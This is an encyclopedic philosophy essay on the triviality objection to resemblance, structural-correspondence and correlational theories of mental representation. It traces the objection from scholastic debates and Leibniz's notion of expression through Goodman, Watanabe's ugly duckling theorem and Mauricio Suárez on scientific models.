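# The triviality objection to resemblance and correlational theories of mental representation

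## What a theory of mental representation must explain

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a mental representation is a state inside a mind, brain or machine that is about something, usually something outside it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such states to explain behaviour. On the usual account, a rat finds its way back to food because cells in its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, represent where the rat is. A pedestrian steps back from the kerb because she has seen that a cab is coming. These explanations work well enough in practice, but nobody has a settled account of what makes the firing of some cells represent a place, a cab or anything else. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes this gap as "a void hidden away in the foundations of the cognitive sciences".

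Two families of theories try to explain mental representation with fairly ordinary relations. Resemblance theorists hold that an inner state represents a thing by being like it, or by sharing its structure. Correlational theorists hold that the state represents a thing by varying with it. The triviality objection to both is that likeness, shared structure and correlation are so common that, if they were enough for representation, almost everything would represent almost everything. How serious the objection is depends on what a theory of representation has to explain.

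### Vehicle and content

The physical state that does the representing is the vehicle, and what the vehicle is about is its content. On a road map the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is the lie of the roads. In a brain the vehicle might be the firing of one neuron or the joint activity of thousands. Philosophers also use the word "vehicle", as Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes, when they want to talk about such a state without yet deciding what content it has, or whether it has any. (AI researchers' word "feature" slides between vehicle and content, as the forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out.)

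A representation's vehicle and its content differ most sharply in their causal roles. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan holds that a representation affects a cognitive process only through its vehicle. The next neuron responds to voltage and chemistry, and it would respond in the same way whatever the firing was about.

Suppose a system contains a unit, which could be a neuron, a small group of neurons or an element of an artificial network, that usually fires when a horse is in view. On a dark night it sometimes fires at a cow. Similar cases have long been familiar in the literature. In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian imagines someone who mistakes a horsey-looking cow for a horse, and *Representation and Normativity*, a set of university lecture notes, describes a cow standing in the dark. Most people would say that the firing, which is the vehicle, has the content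 *horse*, and that the unit got things wrong on the dark night. A theory of representation has to justify both judgements.

### The status question and the content question

A theory of mental representation must explain what makes the unit's firing a representation at all, when so many other physical events are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the representational status question. The theory must also answer the content question, which is why the firing represents horses and not cows, brown things or the weather.

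Martínez gives one example about status and one about content. Very many cognitive scientists will say that activity in the visual cortex represents something and that the colour of a neuron does not, and they would like a principled way to tell such cases apart. Many also believe that place cells, the hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, at least sometimes represent places and not days of the week. In this second example, it is already agreed that the cells represent something, but a theory still has to explain why they represent places.

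Philosophers disagree about how far the question of what makes a state a representation can be separated from the question of what it represents. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) argues that researchers tend to confuse the role of representing with content, or to ignore the role altogether. Ramsey suggests that some theories usually seen as rivals answer different questions. Shea does not separate the two questions, and offers accounts meant to answer both at once. Even if Shea is right, the distinction is useful for judging the triviality objection, because a theory can get one question wrong while answering the other tolerably well.

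### Four tests

Representation is usually one-way. A portrait of a duke represents the duke, but the duke does not represent the portrait. Martínez therefore requires a theory to allow that A can represent B without B representing A. Two friends can still think about each other, so the requirement rules out only theories on which representation has to be mutual. This is a problem for resemblance theories because resemblance is symmetric. If the portrait resembles the duke, the duke also resembles the portrait.

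A representation can also be wrong. Many philosophers treat this as the mark of the real thing, and the contrast they usually draw is with what they call natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has the example of Colleen, who has spots. If the spots mean measles in the natural sense, then Colleen has measles. If she turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant it. The sentence "Colleen has measles" is different, because it keeps its meaning when it is false. Thoughts are like the sentence in this respect, and so is the horse unit if its firing at the cow was a mistake. Misrepresentation is a case in which the vehicle keeps its content and the world fails to match. (Some representations are closer to orders than to reports, and Martínez counts an order that ought not to be obeyed as the corresponding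 failure.)

Error is puzzling because, as Shea observes, whether a pattern of firing is correct depends on things outside the animal that seem to make no difference to how the brain then processes it. Yet we often explain failures by appeal to error. The rat sets off in the wrong direction because its cells misrepresent where it is. A man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is misses his train by about fifteen minutes, and the size of his mistake explains how late he is. A theory that left no room for error would rule out such explanations.

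A theory must also explain how people can think about things that are absent or unreal, such as an apple shut in a rucksack, a mountain in Tibet, the eventual explosion of the sun and Harry Potter (Shea's examples). Most relations hold only if both of the things they relate exist. Nobody can sit next to Harry Potter, and he has never caused anyone to do anything, though thoughts about him have. So anyone who explains representation in terms of an ordinary relation must explain what happens when one of the two things doesn't exist.

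Finally, content is fairly definite. Shea remarks that a theory would be hopeless if it implied that every state in a system represents everything the system has dealings with. But he asks only for as much precision as we need to explain success by correct representation and failure by incorrect representation, which may be less than the precision of an English noun. A theory can fall short even of this. It may not settle how far out in the world the content lies, at the horse or at the pattern of light that the horse throws on the retina. It may not settle which of the horse's properties counts, since a horse is also an animal, a large brown object and a possession. Or it may leave open whether the content is *horse* or a disjunction such as *horse or cow*. Philosophers speak of indeterminacy when a theory fails to single out one content among several that satisfy it equally well.

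A theory of mental representation can allow for error only if it gives mental states definite content. Egan's reason is that a state misrepresents when it occurs and its condition of accuracy does not hold. If nothing fixes that condition, no occurrence of the state can count as misrepresentation.

Most theorists in this debate also accept that an account of mental content must not presuppose meaning. The word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think about cats. Explaining thoughts about cats in the same way would be circular.

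### Three relations: a portrait, a map and a thermometer

A vehicle resembles what it represents to the extent that the two share properties. A painted face, for example, can have the sitter's colouring and long jaw.

Structural correspondence is less direct. It pairs items on one side with items on the other so that relations among the first match relations among the second. The dots on a map look nothing like towns, but each dot can be paired with a town so that when one dot lies between two others, its town lies between theirs. The correspondence is an isomorphism when the pairing is one-to-one and leaves nothing on either side unmatched. An ordinary map falls well short of that because it leaves out nearly everything in the country it depicts.

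Correlation is any statistical dependence between a vehicle and a condition in the world, whether or not one causes the other. The height of the column in a thermometer goes up and down with the temperature of the air, so that a reading of the column is evidence about the air. The usual way to make this exact is with probabilities. Where *A* is the vehicle's being in a certain state and *B* is the condition in the world, the state indicates the condition when

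P(*B* | *A*) > P(*B*),

that is, when *B* is more probable given *A* than it is without that information. By this standard the horse unit's firing indicates a horse so long as it makes a horse more likely than before, and how much more likely depends on how common horses and dark-night cows are.

Portraits, maps and thermometers are slightly misleading examples because people look at them and interpret them. In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien contrasts the common view that representation is a relation between two things, a vehicle and an object, with a minority view that adds a third, an interpretation. On the minority view, a map that has no effect on anyone's thinking is not about anything; it only has the capacity to prompt thoughts about the land. If that is correct, matching the land is not enough to make a map represent it, even though maps are among the most favorable cases for a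 resemblance theory. A theory of mental representation also can't appeal to an interpreter inside the head unless it explains how that interpreter's own states come to be about anything.

### The objection as an argument

Let *R* be any one of the three relations. The triviality objection then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that bearing *R* to a thing is enough to represent it.
2. Nearly everything bears *R* to a great many things.
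3. So nearly everything represents a great many things (from 1 and 2).
4. But most things represent nothing, and the things that do represent have fairly definite contents.
5. So bearing *R* to a thing is not enough to represent it (3 and 4 conflict, and 1 is to blame).

The reasoning is valid, so a defender of *R* has to deny premise 2 or premise 4. Premise 2 needs separate support for each relation. It is easy to believe that any two objects share some property, harder to show that any two share a structure, and harder still to show that a given neuron correlates with a great many things at once. A defender can also restrict *R*, by counting only certain properties or only strong correlations, until premise 2 is no longer true of it.

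Premise 4 makes two claims, and the objection takes a different form according to which of them theorists press.

One form of the triviality objection is that these theories count too many things as representations. Egan reports Ramsey's condition that an account of mental representation should not imply that lots of clearly non-representational things represent. Martínez gives a river pebble as an example of something that plainly does not represent. The horse unit, a neuron, raises the probability that a horse is near, but so do hoofprints in the mud and a cloud of flies. If raising that probability were enough for representation, the flies would represent the horse as well as the neuron does.

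In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga argues for accepting many more representations than philosophers usually do, including activity in the cells that carry signals out of the eye and states in animals with very simple minds. *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, a reply to Artiga, describes the liberal view as extending even to some internal states of plants and bacteria, and argues that Artiga has not met the real challenge, which is about what such representations would explain. This dispute is unresolved, but it concerns where representation begins among living things, so it does not support a theory that counts pebbles and hoofprints as representations.

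In the other form of the objection, the horse unit does represent something, but the theory assigns it too many contents. The unit fires at horses, but also at horses-or-cows-on-a-dark-night, at horse-shaped outlines, and whenever a certain kind of pattern falls on the retina. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* describes a parallel case in which a neural state varies with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. If varying with a condition is enough for representing it, the state represents all of these.

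This form of the objection has force because it shows that the theory cannot account for error. If a state represents whatever reliably sets it off, then the unit makes no mistake when it fires at a cow on a dark night. Cows in the dark are among the things that reliably set it off, so its content must have been *horse or cow on a dark night* all along, and the firing was correct. Cummins states the general point in the chapter *Covariance II*: "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." Each apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content, so no firing ever counts as false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement built with "or".

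A repair for one form of triviality can leave the other unsolved. A rule that only brain states can represent would exclude the pebbles, flies and hoofprints, but it would not settle whether the unit's content is *horse* or *horse or cow on a dark night*. A rule that gives every object exactly one content, the thing it is most like, would make content definite, but the pebble would still represent something, namely some other pebble.

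### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The argument's conclusion is that *R* is not sufficient, which leaves open whether it is necessary. Having four sides is not sufficient for being a square, since oblongs and kites have four sides too, but it is necessary. Finding more four-sided figures that aren't squares would be no evidence against that requirement. Similarly, a correlational theorist can admit that flies and hoofprints correlate with horses and still hold that no inner state could be about horses unless it, or states like it, had at some point correlated with them.

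Much of the field now holds this view. Shea regards correlation and structural correspondence as too liberal on their own, but thinks each is a plausible ingredient in a theory of content. Martínez similarly concludes that some link between vehicle and world looks indispensable, but that a theory needs more than the candidate links to distinguish good contents from bad. An ingredient may also not be needed in every case. Correspondence might help to fix the contents of some states, and correlation the contents of others.

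A theory can survive the objection and still be false. Anyone who thinks that *R* is necessary must still account for representations of things that do not exist, such as Harry Potter. These are the obvious place to look for a counterexample, and a single clear case of representation without *R* would refute the claim. If the further condition picks out the right contents without *R*, then *R* contributes nothing. And if theorists have to make the combination of *R* and the further condition very elaborate before it yields the right contents, then, as Egan worries, we would be left wondering why that particular relation should determine content at all.

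## Likeness and lawful correspondence from the scholastics to Leibniz

By the fourteenth century philosophers had already tried to explain thought by likeness, and had met several of these difficulties. The scholastics, who taught philosophy and theology in the medieval universities, asked what makes a thought about a sheep a thought about that sheep. King (2007), in *Rethinking Representation in the Middle Ages*, finds four answers in their work: the thought has the same form as the sheep, it is a likeness of the sheep, the sheep causes it, or it signifies the sheep rather as a word would. (A form, in the philosophy that the scholastics took over from Aristotle, is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is.)

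Many writers held all four accounts at once. On the combined account, a sheep standing in front of Socrates causes its form to enter his soul, the form makes his soul like the sheep, and the result serves him as an inner word for it. King argues that the four accounts are independent. He also argues that opinion shifted from form and likeness towards causation and signification between Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century and William of Ockham in the fourteenth. The shift was partly a response to cases in which the form or the likeness was present but representation seemed to be missing or to run in the wrong direction.

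### The sheep and the air

According to the theory of shared form, a sheep's form makes suitable matter into a sheep, and the same form in a soul makes the soul think of a sheep. How the form got into the soul is irrelevant. Bonaventure, for instance, held that God could put a form directly into the mind.

However, if Socrates's thought represents the sheep because the two share a form, then the sheep also represents the thought, and each represents itself. A defender could accept these consequences, but King reports that the scholastics soon dropped that reply. Another defence was that a form represents only when it is in a soul. King objects that the shared form then explains why the thought is about a sheep rather than a goat, but not why it is about anything at all. That depends on the nature of the soul, which nobody had explained. In the terms introduced earlier, the theory answers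 the content question but not the status question.

Aquinas thought the answer depended on how the form is present. The blackness of a sheep's fleece must cross the air to reach Socrates's eye, yet the air does not turn black. He said that the colour is in the air "intentionally", and that the sheep's form is in the soul in the same way, which is why the soul does not become a sheep.

But if intentional presence is enough for representation, the air between Socrates and the sheep represents the colour of the fleece, and perhaps the sheep too. The theory counts too many things as representations. Aquinas seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that air and water are "perceptive of color". King suggests in his defence that representation need not be confined to minds, since a statue of Hercules represents Hercules and a mirror image represents whoever stands before the mirror. The comparison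 is limited, because a statue has a sculptor and an audience and the air has neither. Aquinas also never explained what intentional presence consists in, so nobody could check which things have it.

John Duns Scotus, writing a generation later, separated the act of thinking, which comes and goes in the soul, from the form that the act is about. This is close to the modern distinction between vehicle and content, which King points out Aristotle's framework could not accommodate. The act of thinking about a sheep no longer had to resemble a sheep, but it was harder to explain what kind of existence the content had. If the content has no existence of its own, the mind no longer shares anything with the sheep, and if it has some, the theory needs a new class of half-real objects. Ockham at first accepted such objects but later rejected them.

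### Crathorn's coloured soul

In the Aristotelian vocabulary, two things are alike when they have the same quality, as two red shirts do, so likeness too requires a shared form. A soul that represents red by being like it would then have to be red. It is also hard to see how an immaterial thought could be like a material sheep. The thought would surely be much more like any other immaterial thing.

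William Crathorn, who taught at Oxford around 1330, accepted that a soul that sees or understands a colour is really coloured, and held that the colour outside causes the colour within. His contemporary Robert Holcot replied that Crathorn's soul must be a chameleon. Crathorn tried to make the idea less odd by saying that the same redness is extended in a stone and unextended in a soul.

Crathorn thought that only things of the same kind can be alike, so white cannot be a likeness of red. He therefore avoided the objection that everything is like everything else in some respect. But he still faced the objection that if the soul represents the stone by sharing its quality, the stone should also represent the soul. King concludes that literal likeness explains representation no better than shared form does.

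General ideas gave Crathorn more trouble, because a concept of colour as such would have to be a likeness of both black and white, which are opposites. Meier-Oeser (2004) reports in *Mental Language and Mental Representation in Late Scholastic Logic* that Crathorn therefore denied that general concepts are likenesses of things. He held that when people think of colour in general, they use a mental likeness of the word "colour".

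### Pictures, and why a likeness fits too many things

Most scholastics preferred to model likeness on pictures. A sketch of a sheep pictures the sheep even though the sketch is flat and lifeless. One could say that the sketch shares some of the sheep's properties, such as its outline, and that the others don't count. King objects that this still relies on literal likeness for the properties that do count, and that it is hard to say which those are.

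Alternatively, one could say that the features of the sketch correspond to the features of the sheep under some rule. In a monochrome sketch, a certain grey stands for the cream of a merino's wool, though nothing in the sketch is cream. Blueprints and circuit diagrams work this way too. The rule preserves form, which philosophers would now call structure, so this is an early version of structural correspondence.

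King asks whether a sketch shaded grey is a monochrome picture of a merino or a full-colour picture of a grey sheep. The marks on the paper are the same either way, and only the rule for reading them differs. Anyone who holds a theory of this sort therefore needs to say which rule the mind follows, and King finds no sign that any medieval author tried.

Ockham also argued that an image represents no individual more than it represents another that is extremely similar. King illustrates this with a photograph of Socrates, which fits Socrates's twin just as well. Inspecting the photograph will not reveal whether he has a twin. Ockham's examples were two similar patches of white, two equal amounts of heat, and two men. Since we can think about one man and not his double, likeness cannot be the precise reason why we understand one thing rather than another.

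Here likeness gives a representation too many contents, though the problem is mild because the extra contents all closely resemble the intended one. A critic who allowed likeness in any respect could add many more. But Ockham's argument works even against a strict standard of likeness, since the twins might meet any standard short of identity.

Ockham appealed to causes to settle which thing a thought is about. A hoofprint, like an image, fits any number of horses, but a print is by nature made by a particular horse. Likewise, a thought of Socrates is about Socrates because he, and not his twin, naturally causes it. Ockham held that even a thought God produces directly is about the twin who would have caused it in the ordinary course of nature. King remarks that a plain causal rule is too broad, since a sunburn would represent the sun and a child its parents. Ockham tried to narrow the rule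 by counting only certain effects as impressions.

Scholars dispute whether Ockham gave up likeness altogether. Meier-Oeser cites a passage in which Ockham says that a concept can stand for things because it is a likeness of them. King regards Ockham's continued use of the word "likeness" as an empty formula. King's reading fits the argument about twins better, at least for thoughts about individuals.

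Two centuries later Johann Eck, better known as an opponent of Luther, used the same argument against Ockham. If concepts signify by likeness, Eck wrote, no concept signifies just one individual, because a likeness represents one very similar thing no more than another. He anticipated the reply that the concept signifies whichever thing helped to cause it, and answered that causation rather than likeness would then make the concept represent.

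### Calling a concept a likeness because it represents

Few scholastics were willing to deny, as Eck did, that concepts are likenesses. They usually changed what "likeness" meant instead. Andreas de Novocastro, in the fourteenth century, distinguished likeness of configuration from a mental likeness that a single concept could bear to utterly dissimilar things. The Scottish logician William Manderston and the Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto went further in the sixteenth century and reversed the order of explanation.

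Soto wrote that a painted image is like the king because it has similar lines. A concept has no such lines, and we call it a likeness of its object because it represents that object by its own nature. Manderston called this "intentional" likeness, and he saw that it solved the problem of direction. If *a* has the same outline as *b*, then *b* has the same outline as *a*, but *a* can be an intentional likeness of *b* whether or not *b* is an intentional likeness of *a*.

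The reversal saves the theory from triviality, since a concept is now a likeness only of what it represents, but likeness can then no longer explain representation. Manderston says that to be an intentional likeness of a thing is just to represent it naturally. It is therefore circular to say that a concept represents Socrates because it is an intentional likeness of him.

Manderston and Soto did propose something in place of likeness. Manderston considers the answer that the concept represents mainly by its own nature, with likeness as a partial cause. Soto points to the concept's origin in an intellect that carries a "species" of the object, a trace or stand-in through which a mind or a sense can know it. Meier-Oeser takes this to mean that likeness has become a relation among at least three items: the concept, the object, and an intellect that the object has affected. This improves on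 two-term resemblance, but the question then becomes what makes the species stand for anything.

### Francisco Suárez on two kinds of likeness

Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Spanish Jesuit, discusses species at length in his commentary on Aristotle's *De anima*. (He is not Mauricio Suárez, the present-day critic of similarity theories.) Francisco Suárez denies that a species is the same kind of thing as its object. White and black are contraries and exclude each other, but one eye can hold the species of both at once. If the species of white were itself white, it would interfere with seeing black. If the species of a colour were a colour, we should also be able to see it in the air. He adds that the imagination contains no sound. Crathorn's view that the soul is coloured would be hard to defend against these arguments.

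Francisco Suárez considers an objection from Durandus, a fourteenth-century theologian. Durandus argues that a species is a likeness of its object, and things that differ in kind are not alike, so the species and its object must be of the same kind. Suárez answers by distinguishing likeness in being, which requires sameness of kind, from representational likeness, which does not.

Francisco Suárez says more in a treatise on the Trinity, which Meier-Oeser quotes. According to Suárez, the Son is an image of the Father through a real unity of nature, and a painting has some real agreement with its subject, at least in outward shape. The "word of the mind", the concept that a thinker forms, has no such agreement with its object. We call it an image of the object because it represents it, and he extends the point to the species in the senses and the intellect. Suárez therefore agrees with Soto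 and Manderston that representation comes first and the name "likeness" follows from it.

Francisco Suárez also refused to explain thought by a shared form. Cajetan, a leading follower of Aquinas, had said that in knowing a thing the intellect becomes that thing, though "intelligibly" and not really. Suárez replied that he could find nothing in reality that this word referred to, only a mental power, a species, and an ordinary union between the two.

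His account of vision comes close to a theory of corresponding parts. He thinks that a species in the eye or a mirror is extended, and that its different parts represent different parts of the object. If half of a mirror breaks off, the remaining half shows half a face. But this cannot be his general account of representation, because he holds that species in the intellect have no parts.

Modern readers take Francisco Suárez to locate representation in the act of thinking. Spruit (2019), in *Francisco Suárez, Theory of Species and Abstraction*, says that the species helps produce the act and determine its object, but that the mind becomes like the object only in the act itself. Renemann, in *The Mind's Focus as an Efficient Cause*, similarly reports that for Suárez the act of thought is itself the "formal representation", which refers the mind directly to the thing outside. Drouin (1950),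 defending Aquinas in *L'entitatif et l'intentionnel*, considers this a serious loss because it makes the object only an outside helper in producing knowledge, with no part in giving the mind its form.

None of these texts states the triviality objection outright, and reading it into them would be a mistake. The objection is that likeness is not sufficient for representation. Francisco Suárez argues that likeness in being is not necessary, since there are cases of representation without it. He comes closest to the triviality objection when he insists that a theory must not give a state too many contents. He rejects Durandus's suggestion that a single species might represent both white and black because, he says, anyone who saw white would then have to see black as well, and that is false.

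### Leibniz on expression

The distinction between two sorts of likeness does not define representational likeness. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defined a relation that could supply the missing definition. In a letter of October 1687 to the theologian Antoine Arnauld, he wrote that one thing expresses another when there is a "constant and regular relation" between what can be said of the one and of the other. His example was a perspective drawing, which expresses the solid figure it depicts.

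An earlier paper, *What Is an Idea?*, gives a longer list of examples. A model expresses a machine, speech expresses thoughts, numerals express numbers, and an equation expresses a circle, though it looks nothing like one. Leibniz says that in each case someone can pass from relations within the expression to knowledge of the corresponding properties of the thing expressed. He adds that some expressions have a basis in nature and others rest partly on convention.

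In the *New Essays*, his reply to John Locke, Leibniz used geometrical projections to argue that even sensations of colour and pain have an orderly relation to their causes. The shadow of a circle on a slanted board is a projection of this kind, and it shows how a relation can be regular without being pictorial. The shadow is an ellipse, so the lines corresponding to the circle's equal radii are not all equal. But a straight line that touches the circle at one point casts a straight shadow that touches the ellipse at one point, and anyone who knows where the lamp and the board are can work back from the ellipse to the circle.

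Leibniz also held that every substance expresses every other. Substances are the basic unified beings, and souls are his model for them. In section 9 of the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he calls each substance a mirror of the whole universe. In the *Monadology* (1714), he argues from physics that matter fills all of space, so any movement affects every other body to some extent, and whoever could see everything could read in one body what happens everywhere. Each soul expresses its own body most distinctly and most other things in a confused way.

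Leibniz is hardly an author of the triviality objection, since he accepts a conclusion that other philosophers treat as absurd. He is also a harder target for it than he first appears, because he does not say that expression is enough for a mind. In the letter to Arnauld, he treats expression as a genus whose species are perception, animal feeling and intellectual knowledge. Perception requires that many things be expressed together in something indivisible. A model of a mill expresses a mill but perceives nothing, because the model is a heap of parts. Animal feeling also requires perceptions distinct enough to be remembered, and thought in the full sense adds self-awareness and a grasp of necessary truths. Simmons (2001), in *Changing the Cartesian Mind*, concludes that Leibniz made representation, not consciousness, the mark of the mental.

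The requirement of unity rules out pebbles and hoofprints, provided that one accepts indivisible substances. It does much less to limit what a soul perceives. Every soul still perceives everything, and the sheep in front of Socrates differs from the far side of the moon only in how distinctly he perceives it. The requirement also makes no room for error in perception itself. In section 14 of the *Discourse*, Leibniz says that our perceptions are always true and that the judgements we add to them deceive us. This is what one would expect if perceiving a thing means standing in a regular relation to it, since such a relation either holds or does not.

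### A rule for any scatter of points

The strength of the account depends on how much the word "regular" rules out, and Leibniz himself gave an argument that it may rule out very little. In section 6 of the *Discourse*, he imagines someone jotting down points at random on a sheet of paper, and says it is possible to find a curve that follows a constant rule and passes through all of them in the order they were made.

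The mathematics is easy to check for three points. Take the pairs (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 4), and look for a curve of the form *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*. The points require that

*a* + *b* + *c* = 3,
4*a* + 2*b* + *c* = 1,
9*a* + 3*b* + *c* = 4.

Subtracting each equation from the next gives 3*a* + *b* = −2 and 5*a* + *b* = 3. So *a* = 2.5, *b* = −9.5 and *c* = 10, and the rule is

*y* = 2.5*x*² − 9.5*x* + 10.

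The search would have succeeded with other numbers too, because three coefficients are enough to fit any three points that have different values of *x*. In general, a formula with *n* coefficients can fit any *n* such points. If values of *x* repeat, one can write a formula for each coordinate in terms of the order in which the hand made the points.

Leibniz argues that the world would have followed some rule however God had made it, and that we call a thing irregular when its rule is very complicated. His subject is the order of the world, and he does not turn the argument against his own definition of expression. Doing so is a reconstruction, though it takes only a short step.

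Suppose the horse unit described earlier fires at strengths 1, 2 and 3 on three mornings, when 3, 1 and 4 boats happen to be in a distant harbour. The formula above then relates the firing to the boats. If any rule will do, the unit expresses the number of boats, and by the same method it expresses the price of eggs. This standard excludes only cases in which the same firing strength occurs with two different numbers of boats.

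The rule is not unique either. One can add any multiple of (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) to it, since that product is zero at all three points. Adding it once gives *y* = *x*³ − 3.5*x*² + 1.5*x* + 4, which fits the same three mornings. For a fourth morning with firing at strength 4, the first rule predicts 12 boats and the second 18. So an unrestricted notion of regularity makes the unit express almost anything, and does not determine how many boats its next state would indicate.

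The requirement that the relation be "constant" excludes anything only if the rule also has to be simple, or if someone fixes it in advance. A constant relation should hold on the fourth morning as well, so a fourth observation can refute either formula. But another formula will fit all four mornings, and the same is true however many observations are made. A theorist who accepted only straight-line rules, by contrast, could deny that the unit expresses the boats, because no straight line passes through the three points.

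Leibniz could reply in this way. He says in the same section that God chose the world that is simplest in its laws and richest in what happens, so the relations that really connect substances are not rules invented afterwards. Chaitin (2006), in *The Limits of Reason*, finds in these pages an early form of the idea that a law explains data only if it is simpler than the data. However, the definition of expression doesn't include simplicity, and a theorist who doesn't share Leibniz's confidence about how God chose would have to add it.

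Interpreters also read the definition itself more strictly. *Leibnizian Expression* (Swoyer 1995) treats expression as a structure-preserving mapping, which lets people reason about the thing expressed by reasoning about what expresses it. This fits Leibniz's talk of corresponding relations better than a bare rule for pairing values does, and it rules out the boat example, at least at first. As the firing rises from 1 to 2 to 3, the number of boats falls from 3 to 1 and then rises to 4, so stronger firing does not consistently correspond to more boats.

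But the mismatch depends on using the ordinary relation of more and fewer. If we define a new relation among the three mornings' harbour counts, on which 1 comes "after" 3 and 4 comes "after" 1, the match is perfect. The mathematician Max Newman proved a general result of this sort about structure in 1928. A defender of lawful correspondence therefore has to say which relations count, just as a defender of likeness has to say which properties do.

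## Why similarity alone does not make a representation

Philosophers still held that a representation is a likeness after the scholastics, and modern critics have mostly attacked the idea where it looks strongest, in theories of pictures and scientific models. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman criticized the simplest version, that A represents B if and only if A appreciably resembles B (quoted in Toon (2012), *Similarity and Scientific Representation*).

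Two things can be about as alike as things get without either representing the other. Goodman (2020) gives everyday examples in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of an essay from his 1972 collection *Problems and Projects*. One dime is not a picture of another, a girl does not represent her twin sister, and two prints from the same negative are not pictures of each other.

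Part of the problem is the one the scholastics faced with shared form. Resemblance is symmetric and reflexive (everything is exactly like itself), so if resemblance were representation, every dime would represent itself and every other dime. Representation is generally neither symmetric nor reflexive.

Some psychologists have questioned whether similarity is symmetric. Amos Tversky reported experiments in which people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. But however we interpret those answers, North Korea does not represent China. A resemblance theorist would need vehicles always to be more similar to the things they represent than those things are to them, and judgements about countries give no reason to expect that.

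Goodman argues that likeness does not make a vehicle a picture of something, even when the vehicle already refers to that thing. He imagines a printed page that begins and ends with the phrase "the last seven words of this page". The opening phrase refers to the closing one and is like it in every way that matters, yet it isn't a picture of it. Strictly, this is a point about pictures, because the opening phrase certainly is *about* the closing one. But it would have been about the last seven words whatever they were, so the likeness contributes nothing.

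### Counting shared properties

Goodman also complains that any two things are alike in some respect. If similarity means sharing at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if it means sharing all properties, no two things are similar. The obvious compromise is to say that things are more alike the more properties they share.

Suppose the world contains just four objects: the horse unit from earlier (the neuron that usually fires at horses), a horse, a cow and a boat. For the moment, let any class of objects count as a property, namely the property of belonging to that class. Each object is either in a given class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 classes, including the empty one. To find the classes that contain both the unit and the horse, we put those two in and let the cow and the boat be in or out as we please. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 classes:

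- the unit and the horse
- the unit, the horse and the cow
- the unit, the horse and the boat
- all four.

The unit and the boat also share exactly four classes, and so do the cow and the boat. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ classes, and any two objects belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Four more classes contain the unit without the horse, and another four contain the horse without the unit. If we measure resemblance by dividing the properties that two things share by the properties that at least one of them has, the answer for every pair is

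2ⁿ⁻² / (2ⁿ⁻² + 2ⁿ⁻² + 2ⁿ⁻²) = 1/3.

Satosi Watanabe published a result of this kind in 1969 and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. His version counts predicates, the descriptions that could be true of a thing, so *n* is the number of fully specific descriptions instead of the number of objects. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, prefers Watanabe's version because it doesn't assume that properties are classes. The result doesn't depend on there being infinitely many properties, since it holds with only four objects, but Blumson remarks that philosophers usually present it with infinitely many, which makes infinity seem responsible.

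On a plain count of shared properties, there is no one thing that a state is most like. A theory of content therefore cannot give each state a single content by saying that it represents whatever it is most like. The mere fact that everything is a bit like everything else would not rule this out, so the result is worse for such a theory.

Nobody believes that a horse resembles a boat as much as it resembles a cow, so something in the argument has to go. Many philosophers would say that being a horse or a boat is not a genuine property. Blumson shows that it is surprisingly hard to turn this thought into a rule. David Armstrong, for instance, rejected "or" properties and negative ones but accepted "and" properties whenever something has both parts. Suppose, then, that *red* and *square* are genuine, and that something is both. *Red and square* is then genuine too. But being red is the same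 as being either red or red-and-square, so *red* is itself an "or" property. It can survive the ban only if *red* and *red and square* are the same property. The same goes for *square*, so all three must be one property. On these rules each thing has at most one property, and any two different things resemble each other to degree zero instead of a third. (Blumson does not claim that every selective view of properties collapses like this.)

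Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently. With two horses, a cow and a boat, for example, we could give a weight of 1 to the class of the two horses, 1 to the class of the three animals, and 0 to everything else. The horses then share all their weight, so they resemble each other to degree 1. A horse and the cow share half of their weight, and a horse and the boat share none. Blumson adds general constraints, such as that an "or" property should never weigh more than either of its parts, and he admits that difficulties remain when there are infinitely many properties.

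Giving some properties more weight than others restores our ordinary judgements of similarity, but for representation it matters where the weights come from. David Lewis holds that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whereas Goodman thinks that a property's importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, for example, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and each owner about where they are going.

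Neither answer much helps a theorist who wants to explain thought by likeness. If the weights depend on interests, the theorist has to explain how the pilot's interest comes to be about weight. If the weights are objective, they are presumably the same for every neuron in every head, so it is unclear how they could make one neuron represent horses and its neighbour boats.

Goodman also says that once we specify the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary. To say that two suitcases are similar in being red is just to say that they are both red. So a resemblance theorist who names the property that vehicle and object share still has to explain why sharing it makes one represent the other.

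### Mauricio Suárez on scientific models

Mauricio Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, developed similar worries into a systematic case against theories that reduce representation to similarity or isomorphism and treat scientists' purposes as inessential. He discusses the scale models, graphs and equations that scientists use to reason about the world. Poznic (2016), in *Representation and Similarity*, examines each of Suárez's arguments and defends similarity, but only as a necessary condition for representation.

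Suárez separates the *means* of a representation from its *constituents*. The means is the relation that someone relies on, at a given time, when reasoning from the vehicle to its target (the thing it represents). The constituents are whatever relation is necessary and sufficient for the vehicle to represent the target. An engineer might reason about a bridge by relying on the match between its proportions and those of a graph. That match is then her means, but it doesn't follow that the graph represents the bridge because of it.

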